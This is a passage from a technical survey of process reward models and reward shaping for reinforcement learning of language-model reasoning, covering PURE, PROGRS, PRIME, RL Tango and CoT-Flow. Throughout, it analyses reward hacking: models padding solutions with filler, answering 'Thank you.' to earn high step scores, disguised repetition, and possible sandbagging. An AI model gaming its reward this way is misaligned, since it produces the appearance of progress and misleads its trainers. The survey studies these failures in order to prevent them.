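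*SHAPE* also says that MRT's intermediate potentials cancel when summed over a solution. But they don't cancel in the formula it gives for MRT, which subtracts a different potential from $S$ for each segment. If they did cancel, a detour couldn't increase the total and sandbagging would be pointless.

The evidence for sandbagging is the drop rate, the share of neighbouring boundary pairs where the estimated potential falls. It fluctuated widely and spiked late in training under MRT, while it declined steadily under SHAPE. But each potential is estimated from eight forced answers, so the estimates are noisy. Two independent estimates show a drop about 40% of the time if the true potential stays at 0.5, and about 7% of the time if it stays at 0.99. A model whose potentials are close to 0 or 1 therefore has a low drop rate even if no segment changes the true potential.

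SHAPE's weight also penalises drops directly, so it should reduce them whether or not MRT's model was exploiting anything. Deliberate sandbagging would also require recoveries to follow drops unusually often, and this drop-and-recovery pattern would have to earn more reward and become more common during training. Noisier training would explain short spikes in the drop rate at least as well as a learned strategy would.

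### PURE and the minimum score

PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, bases the reward on a solution's lowest step score instead of the differences between successive scores. Another step can lower that minimum but can't raise it, so adding high-scoring filler or recovering from a drop doesn't increase the reward. The disadvantage is that a mistake keeps its low score even if the model later corrects it.

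The actual training runs use a smooth approximation. The trainer multiplies each score $r_t$ by a weight that is larger for lower scores,

$$r_t^* = \frac{e^{-r_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-r_k/\tau}}\, r_t,$$

and then adds up the results as usual, with $\tau = 0.1$. If one score is far below the others, it gets almost all the weight and the sum is close to the minimum. If the scores are close together, some of the incentive to pad returns. In the earlier example with real steps at 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, three filler steps at 0.95 raise the total from 0.84 to 0.87. At the point where the model chooses between filler and the real third step, filler has a reward-to-go of 0.49 and the real step 0.36. That lead of 0.13 is larger than the 0.10 under Delta. An exact minimum would give both steps 0.

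Cheng and colleagues trained three models with the success reward alone, with the PRM alone, and with the PRM plus a success reward on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before (%) | Success reward (%) | PRM (%) | PRM + some success rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
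| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With the minimum, the PRM alone did about as well as the success reward, without using any reference answers, and runs with a PRM reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two rewards did best on all three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beat the success reward by five points, mostly because of AMC 2023, where the model trained with both rewards solved 33 of the 40 problems and the one trained with only the success reward solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the lead was only 0.6 points.

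These figures come from the best saved version of each model, which matters because every run with the PRM alone eventually failed. In one run, the process reward began to rise at about training step 270 while the success rate fell sharply. The model had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text so far, so its score for a polite sentence can't reflect the missing solution that should follow. An extra step can never raise the minimum score, so a very short response with a high score is hard to improve on. A forward difference that keeps the final score would reward the same ending. If the question scores 0.5 and "Thank you." scores 0.9, the model earns 0.4 without attempting the problem.

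An alternative baseline caused a different failure. It subtracted an average reward for every step, which penalised solutions with many steps. The model stopped leaving blank lines, so the PRM treated its whole solution as one step.

Success rewards prevented the empty answers but not every collapse. In a run with doubled process rewards, some responses that the answer checker marked correct became long and repetitive at step 361, and training collapsed four steps later. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no success reward to responses that a program flagged as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words. A forward difference would not prevent this kind of repetition either. If the repetition leaves the score unchanged, it earns 0, and the success reward then makes the whole response more likely.

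### Process scores that depend on the outcome

Another remedy limits how much a persuasive wrong answer can gain. PROGRS, the method in Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati's *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares whole solutions to the same question instead of successive steps. It gives each solution an average of its PRM scores, reduced if neighbouring scores vary a lot. It then subtracts the average for all wrong solutions in the group from each wrong solution's score, and leaves the scores of correct solutions unchanged. Finally, it multiplies the result by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage.

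In one example, a wrong solution assumes that four variables are equal and reasons fluently from there. Its process score is 0.736, and the average for the wrong solutions is 0.643, so its bonus is only 0.093. Wrong solutions gain nothing on average, but the most convincing ones still gain relative to the others.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that this centring reduces noise without changing the average update. That would be true if they subtracted the same number from every solution. They subtract it only from wrong ones, and whether a solution is wrong depends on what the model wrote. If $\mu$ is the average score of wrong solutions, treated as a constant, the subtraction contributes

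$$-\lambda\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-S)\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = -\lambda\mu\,\nabla P(\text{wrong}) = \lambda\mu\,\nabla P(\text{correct}).$$

Centring is therefore equivalent to adding a success reward of $\lambda\mu$. This gives correctness more weight, which is useful but is not purely a reduction in noise.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with eight solutions per question and compared the method with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only the success reward.

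| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 68.4%, 674 tokens | 31.3%, 944 tokens |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8%, 700 tokens | 30.8%, 976 tokens |
| PROGRS | 74.9%, 684 tokens | 35.1%, 958 tokens |

Removing the centring from PROGRS lowered accuracy on five of six benchmarks and lengthened responses on four. The changes in length were at most about 10%, far smaller than in the collapses under raw step scores. Even with centring, responses were slightly longer with PROGRS than with DAPO on four of the six benchmarks. The PROGRS process score is an average, so filler that scores above the average still raises it.

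With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS did best on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, but a DAPO run beat it on both AIME sets and on AMC 2023, where DAPO scored 66.0% and PROGRS scored 57.0%.

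## Process reward models that are updated during training

A PRM with fixed weights becomes less reliable as reinforcement learning goes on. It was trained on solutions by earlier models, and the policy soon produces text unlike those solutions. Text that the PRM overrates also earns more reward, so it becomes more common during training. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed.

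Estimates of success go out of date as the policy changes, even if they were accurate at first. Suppose the old policy succeeded 20% of the time from one prefix and 60% from the next, so the step between them received a reward of 0.4. Once the policy succeeds 90% of the time from both, the same step should receive a reward of 0.

The obvious remedy is to keep retraining the PRM, but this takes a lot of resources. In January 2025, DeepSeek gave three reasons for training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without a PRM. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the process. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues,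 2025) describes similar obstacles and estimates that labelling steps by sampling completions requires generating about ten times as many solutions as sampling the solutions alone.

Retraining also raises a problem for subtraction, because the potential now changes while the trainer is paying out differences in it.

### Matching the snapshots

In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the 1999 theorem to potentials that change over time. Their shaping reward is

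$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$ and reaches $s'$ at time $t'$. The two potentials may come from different snapshots of the PRM. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the conditions. The trainer must use the potential current when the agent arrives in a state and the one current when it leaves, and solutions that end need a terminal potential that doesn't depend on the agent's choices, usually zero.

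For a language model, this means that the value added for a prefix must equal the value later subtracted for it. Let $\Phi^{+}(p_t)$ be the score that the trainer adds when the model reaches prefix $p_t$, and $\Phi^{-}(p_t)$ the score that it subtracts at the next step. With no discount and a zero terminal potential, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t = -\Phi^{-}(p_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[\Phi^{+}(p_t) - \Phi^{-}(p_t)\big].$$

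The second sum vanishes if the two scores for each prefix match. Otherwise, every mismatched prefix adds something to the total.

Suppose an update raises every score by 0.02, and the trainer computes each reward by subtracting a score from before the update from one after it. Each intermediate step then earns an extra 0.02 even if it achieves nothing. Fifty such steps earn an extra 1.0, as much as a correct answer with a success weight of 1, so the model can again increase its reward by padding the solution. This happens even if the scores don't keep rising during the solution, because the same gap between the two snapshots is added at every step.

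The table compares four ways of scoring a solution with 50 intermediate steps. Each update raises all scores by 0.02.

| How the trainer scores each step | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| One snapshot for the whole solution | 0 |
| The latest snapshot for each new prefix, with its score stored and reused at the next step | 0 |
| The latest snapshot for both scores in each difference, with three updates during the solution | −0.06 |
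| A new snapshot for the score after each step and an old one for the score before it | +1.00 |

Under the third rule, each difference uses a single snapshot, but an update between two steps still changes the total reward, because the trainer adds the old score for the prefix between them and then subtracts the new one. If updates raise scores, the third rule causes a small loss once per update, while the fourth rule produces a gain at every step. If updates lower scores, both signs reverse, and the fourth rule penalises long solutions.

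Several ordinary arrangements could produce a mismatch:

- a trainer stores the "before" scores when it collects solutions, updates the PRM, and then computes fresh "after" scores;
- separate machines score different prefixes and receive the PRM's new weights at different times;
- an agent works on a task for hours while the trainer updates the PRM several times.

For mathematics problems, the trainer can fix this by waiting until a solution is complete and scoring all its prefixes with one snapshot. It should use the same snapshot for every solution to a question. If longer solutions finish later and are scored with a newer snapshot, their total is $-\Phi_{\text{new}}(p_0)$ instead of $-\Phi_{\text{old}}(p_0)$, which lowers it by 0.02 in this example. In a long agent episode, the trainer can store each prefix's score and use it twice, as in the second row.

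The second rule is safe only for training on the reward-to-go. An update between two prefixes adds 0.02 to the difference between their scores without any progress, and the reward-to-go includes the later steps that cancel it. If a trainer uses each difference alone as an advantage, the extra 0.02 remains. It does no harm when every candidate step receives it, but a step that ends the solution doesn't, so training slightly favors longer solutions.

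### Old critics, stored solutions and final scores

Scoring a whole batch with one snapshot keeps the differences consistent within each solution. It leaves three other problems.

PPO's critic learned from the previous snapshot. As training settles, its output approaches $V - \Phi_{\text{old}}$, the success probability minus the old potential. After the update, the sum of the critic's output and the new potential is

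$$U = V + \Phi_{\text{new}} - \Phi_{\text{old}}.$$

The change in the PRM is now an error in the critic's value estimate. With $\lambda = 1$, the error affects only the baseline, so it adds noise. With a lower $\lambda$, it also biases the advantages. If the update raises the score of every unfinished prefix by 0.02, the advantage of a step with many more steps to follow rises by up to 0.02 relative to that of a step that ends the solution. This bias doesn't accumulate with length, unlike the gain from mismatched snapshots, and it fades as the critic adjusts to the new PRM. The trainer could also remove it immediately by adding $\Phi_{\text{old}} - \Phi_{\text{new}}$ to the critic's output. Methods that compare solutions within a group don't have this error because they don't use a critic.

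Reusing old solutions causes a different problem, because their rewards may come from an earlier version of the reward model. PPO often takes several gradient steps on one batch, which is harmless if the trainer calculates the rewards once and keeps them. But some algorithms store individual reasoning steps in a replay buffer and learn from them long afterwards. Suppose an update to the reward model raises a prefix's score from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves later scores unchanged. The reward for the next step is the score after it minus the prefix's score, so a step rewarded before the update gets 0.2 more than an identical step rewarded after it.

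Müller and Kudenko avoid this in their simulated robot tasks by recalculating all the shaping rewards in the buffer after every update to the potential. Both scores in each difference then come from the current snapshot. Bahrpeyma points out that this has a drawback too, because the learner's target moves with every update. Storing the original scores preserves the cancellation within the original episode, but a training batch mixes steps from many episodes and snapshots. He suggests changing the potential only between training phases and discarding the old data, which wastes samples. He found no controlled study of which approach works best, so the choice currently rests on theory.

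The third problem arises when finished solutions keep their PRM scores. Apart from the question's score, which is the same for every solution, the return is then $S + \Phi_k(p_T)$, where $k$ is the current snapshot. Suppose snapshot 1 gives two correct solutions final scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and snapshot 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.9. The update reverses which solution has the higher return. Each update therefore changes the objective, whereas a terminal potential of zero keeps the success reward as the objective throughout.

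### Invariance under a changing potential

Researchers disagree about whether the invariance guarantee still holds under such updates. Müller and Kudenko say it does, citing the 2012 theorem that Kudenko co-wrote, and they use this to justify improving their potential throughout training.

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts how much text a language model still has to write, and they suggest using that prediction as a potential. They write that the guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential changes along with the policy. They recommend training the length model first and then freezing it, but they ran no reinforcement learning to test this.

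Bahrpeyma argues that the difficulty is how a state is defined. The 2012 theorem applies to a decision process in which the state includes the time. If the potential follows a fixed schedule, adding the time to the state is enough. If a PRM is retrained on the policy's own solutions, the state would also have to include everything else the PRM depends on, such as the policy's weights and the data collected so far. He warns that a guarantee for this enlarged process is not a guarantee for the original task.

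When one snapshot scores each complete solution and the terminal potential is zero, snapshot $k$ changes the return of every solution to a question by $-\Phi_k(p_0)$, however the trainer obtained that snapshot. The policies with the highest success rate are therefore optimal before and after every update. Müller and Kudenko's conclusion holds in this case, but the 1999 theorem supports it more directly than the 2012 one, because their method recalculates both potentials with a single snapshot. The other two papers are right that the rewards keep changing, which can destabilise learning even when the optimum does not change.

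The same arithmetic limits what updating the PRM can achieve. When the terminal potential is zero and training uses the reward-to-go, the PRM is only a baseline, so a better PRM can only reduce noise. Updating matters more when training uses each step's score difference as its advantage or keeps the final score in the reward. PRIME (Cui et al.) keeps the final score.

### PRIME and the implicit PRM

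PRIME avoids step labels by using an implicit PRM, which *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced. An implicit PRM is an ordinary language model, $\pi_\phi$, that the trainer compares with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each step is a single token $y_t$, and its reward is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid p_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid p_{t-1})}.$$

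A token's reward is positive if the PRM assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. With PRIME's setting of $\beta = 0.05$, a token that is twice as likely under the PRM as under the reference model gets a reward of $0.05 \times \log 2$, or about 0.035.

The potential of a prefix is the sum of these rewards so far:

$$\Phi(p_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i, \qquad r_t = \Phi(p_t) - \Phi(p_{t-1}), \qquad \Phi(p_0) = 0.$$

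Each token's reward is a forward difference by construction. The trainer doesn't need to score each prefix separately, because the two models' token probabilities already contain that score.

The PRM learns from final answers alone. The trainer converts the total $\Phi(p_T)$ into a predicted probability of success with the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and minimises

$$-S\log\sigma\big(\Phi(p_T)\big) - (1-S)\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(\Phi(p_T)\big)\Big).$$

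A total of 2 corresponds to a predicted success probability of 88%, and a total of −2 to 12%. To reach a total of 2 in a 1,000-token response, the PRM must give each token, on average, about 4% more probability than the reference model does. The 2024 paper reports that adding the step labels from Math-Shepherd did not further improve a PRM trained this way.

One round of PRIME works as follows:

- The policy writes four responses to each of 256 questions, and a program checks the answers.
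- The trainer discards questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
- The PRM and the reference model assign rewards to every token.
- The trainer updates the PRM on the checked answers and the policy on both kinds of reward.

Cui and colleagues describe the order of the last two stages inconsistently. Their pseudocode scores the responses before updating the PRM, while the main text puts the update first. Either order scores the whole batch with one snapshot of the PRM, so the differences telescope. But if the update comes first, the PRM has just been trained on whether each of these responses was correct. Its score for an early prefix can then reflect how that response ended, which breaks the condition that a potential depend only on the prefix.

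### PRIME's total reward

With a discount factor of 1, the process rewards for a response add up to $\Phi(p_T)$, the PRM's log-odds that the answer is correct. This terminal potential is not zero, so policy invariance does not apply.

Before any adjustment for the group average, the reward-to-go at token $t$ is

$$S + \Phi(p_T) - \Phi(p_{t-1}).$$

The last term is a baseline, so on average PRIME trains the policy on the success reward plus a learned score for the complete response.

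Cui and colleagues showed how much the final score matters by comparing four ways to weight each token in REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

| Weight on token $t$ | Use of the implicit PRM |
|---|---|
| $S$ | none |
| $S - V(p_{t-1})$, with $V$ from a trained critic | none |
| $S - \Phi(p_{t-1})$ | as a baseline |
| $S + \Phi(p_T) - \Phi(p_{t-1})$ | as a reward |

The fourth version did much better than the other three on the success reward during training. The researchers conclude that implicit PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. In terms of shaping, the third version is the forward difference with zero terminal potential, which has the invariance guarantee. The fourth, which performed better, keeps the final score and so lacks that guarantee.

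That comparison is somewhat unfair to the third version. A good baseline for a reward of 0 or 1 is a probability, but $\Phi$ is in log-odds and can be far below 0 or above 1. At a prefix with a 30% chance of success and a potential of −2, the average squared weight is $0.21 + 2.3^2 = 5.5$, compared with 0.3 without a baseline. Converting $\Phi$ to a probability first would have been a fairer test of the baseline.

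Subtracting the group average makes the reward depend on response length, as normalising each step reward separately does in GRPO. PRIME computes the average process reward of the other responses to the same question and subtracts it from the reward for each token. If that average is $m$ per token, each extra neutral token, meaning one with a process reward of zero, adds $-m$ to the total. Suppose the other responses are wrong and average −0.002 per token, or −2 for 1,000 tokens. Adding 500 neutral tokens then raises the reward by 1.0, as much as a correct answer does. If the others average +0.002, the same padding lowers the reward by 1.0. Discarding very easy and very hard questions should keep $m$ closer to zero, since most groups will contain both right and wrong answers. Using a single baseline for the whole response would avoid the problem.

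### Online and offline PRMs

To test whether updating the PRM matters, Cui and colleagues compared three versions. One started from the same supervised model as the policy and was updated throughout the run. The other two started from EurusPRM, which had received additional training on 500,000 responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. One of these stayed fixed and the other was updated during the run.

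The fixed PRM was initially highly accurate at telling correct responses from wrong ones, but it gradually got worse as the policy changed, while the two updated PRMs improved. The policy trained with the updated EurusPRM also outperformed the one trained with the fixed copy. Because both runs started from the same PRM, this is direct evidence that updating helped.

The PRM with no prior training produced the best policy. The researchers suggest that data mismatch affected it less because it was trained only on the current policy's responses, while EurusPRM was trained on other models' text. This PRM starts out identical to the reference model, so every token's reward is initially 0. Freezing it at that point would leave only the success reward, so the main comparison with outcome-only training also tests the value of updating the PRM.

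The accuracy measurements are for complete responses. They show that an updated PRM stays accurate on the policy's final answers as the policy changes, which is what matters for $\Phi(p_T)$, but they don't show that its reward for any particular token is correct.

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after some supervised training. The control used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. The average in the table covers five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks.

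| Training | Steps | AMC (%) | MATH-500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | Average of seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0 | 30.1 | 66.2 | 29.8 | 28.8 |
| Success reward | 240 | 47.0 | 73.2 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 160 | 42.2 | 72.0 | 38.7 | 36.5 |
| PRIME | 240 | 50.6 | 78.2 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 57.8 | 79.2 | 42.1 | 43.9 |

After 240 steps, PRIME led the success reward by 4.1 points on average, doing better on six benchmarks and tying on AIME 2024. The abstract highlights a gain of 15.1 points over the supervised model, but that figure includes the effects of the success reward and a much longer run. PRIME also led the success reward by 3.7% in an 800-step comparison and by 4.4% in one with 16 responses per question. The 800-step run stayed stable, so any incentive to add tokens did not cause a collapse like the one under raw step scores.

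PRIME reached the control's training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took longer (680 seconds versus 531), mostly because of the PRM update, but PRIME still needed only about half the total time. The paper reports a 24% increase in time per step, but these times imply 28%.

The abstract also claims that the final model surpasses Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with 10% of its training data. In the detailed results, the final model is ahead on only six, because it scored 79.2% on MATH-500 and the Qwen model scored 79.8%.

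### A verifier trained by reinforcement learning

*RL Tango* (2025) replaces the implicit PRM with a language model that writes out its judgments. This verifier reads a complete solution, marks each step as correct or incorrect, and then judges the final answer. The trainer alternates between updating the policy and updating the verifier, each for some number of training steps, and uses reinforcement learning for both.

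The verifier earns a reward of 1 if its final verdict agrees with the answer checker, plus a smaller reward for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual steps. The researchers expect the verifier's judgments of steps to improve because careful checking leads to better final verdicts. The reward doesn't guarantee this, since a verifier could judge the answer correctly and still mark the wrong step, but the results on ProcessBench suggest that its step judgments did improve. The verifier, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on the benchmark's two hardest subsets.

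Joint training can fail when the verifier learns to reject every solution. Most solutions are wrong early in training, so rejecting them all is usually right. If 90% are wrong, this strategy earns 90% of the available reward for verdicts. The researchers saw their verifier collapse into this strategy, which also made its step rewards useless to the policy. They prevented the collapse by giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions. PRIME's removal of very hard questions serves a similar purpose, because it balances the examples the PRM learns from.

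Tango rewards each step according to the verifier's judgement of that step, not the change in score from the previous one. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step earns $1/K$ if the verifier marks it correct and $-1/K$ if not, so the total stays between −1 and 1. Dividing by $K$ is meant to remove any bias towards a particular number of steps. Tango then normalises the step rewards across the group and sums the normalised rewards from each step onwards, which reintroduces a bias.

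For example, suppose a group contains two solutions, one with five steps and one with ten, and the verifier marks every step correct. The short solution earns 0.2 per step and the long one 0.1, so both total 1. The mean over the fifteen steps is 0.133 and the standard deviation is 0.047. After normalisation, the short solution's steps earn about 1.41 each and total 7.1, while the long solution's earn −0.71 each and total −7.1. If the verifier marks every step incorrect, the signs reverse and the long solution gets the higher total. Rahman and colleagues' model put its whole solution into one step under a similar rule. Tango combines these step rewards with the success reward, and its results show no such collapse.

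Compared with training on outcomes alone, Tango improved accuracy by 25.5% on five mathematics benchmarks and 7.3% on four other reasoning tasks, averaged across three reinforcement learning algorithms. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 25% would count as 25%. Tango also outperformed PRIME in the researchers' tests.

Tango argues that PRIME is easier to exploit because its PRM always gives the same reward for the same text, while Tango's verifier samples its judgments and may judge the same text differently each time. This randomness offers limited protection. If a persuasive phrase raises the chance of a "correct" mark from 60% to 80%, the average reward for that step rises from $0.2/K$ to $0.6/K$, and the policy can still learn to use the phrase. Retraining the verifier is the more convincing defence, because the verifier learns from data that includes the policy's new exploits.

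### Potentials computed from the policy

Some methods compute the potential from the policy itself, without a separate PRM. VinePPO, MRT and SHAPE estimate the chance of success by sampling answers from the current policy or a recent copy. Other methods use the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. These potentials stay up to date without separate training, but they change whenever the policy's weights do.

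Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, use the log-probability of the reference answer as the potential in a method called CoT-Flow. If $y^*$ is that answer and $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, token $t$ earns

$$v_t = \log p_\theta(y^* \mid p_t) - \log p_\theta(y^* \mid p_{t-1}).$$

The rewards sum to the answer's log-probability after the full reasoning (the final potential) minus its log-probability given the question alone. There is no separate reward for success, so the objective comes from the final potential.

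An ordinary policy gradient treats the reward as a fixed number and changes only the probability of writing each token. CoT-Flow also changes the weights to increase the reward directly, which creates a loophole. Suppose the log-probability of the answer is −6 given only the question and −2 after the reasoning, for a total reward of 4. Training could increase the reward to 5 by raising the second log-probability to −1. It could also do so by lowering the first to −7, which makes the model worse at predicting the answer from the question and no better at predicting it after the reasoning.

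The researchers close this loophole with a stop-gradient, written $\operatorname{sg}$, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating how to change the weights:

$$v_t = \log p_\theta(y^* \mid p_t) - \operatorname{sg}\big[\log p_\theta(y^* \mid p_{t-1})\big].$$

The value of the reward is the same as before, but the policy can no longer gain by lowering its own starting point.

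The stop-gradient has a further effect on training. Without it, the intermediate terms cancel in the direct gradient as they do in the reward, leaving only the first and last potentials. With it, the subtracted terms drop out and the direct gradient becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p_\theta(y^* \mid p_t).$$

Training then pushes the policy to predict the answer from every prefix of the solution. The rewards telescope, but their direct gradients do not, so a longer solution contributes more terms to the gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore scale their gradient estimate by the solution's length. They also apply it only to solutions after which the reference answer is more likely than average for the group.

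Their most striking result is a rise from 40.8% to 56.7% for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. It comes from a way of choosing tokens that involves no training, so it doesn't test the stop-gradient or the training reward.

Even with a stop-gradient, the potential changes after each update, so the same prefix gets a different score. The trainer therefore still has to compute the score it adds and the score it subtracts with the same model weights. Mismatched scores are especially risky here because training deliberately raises the probability of the reference answer, so new scores will tend to be higher than old ones. A trainer that adds new scores and subtracts old ones would reward every extra token.
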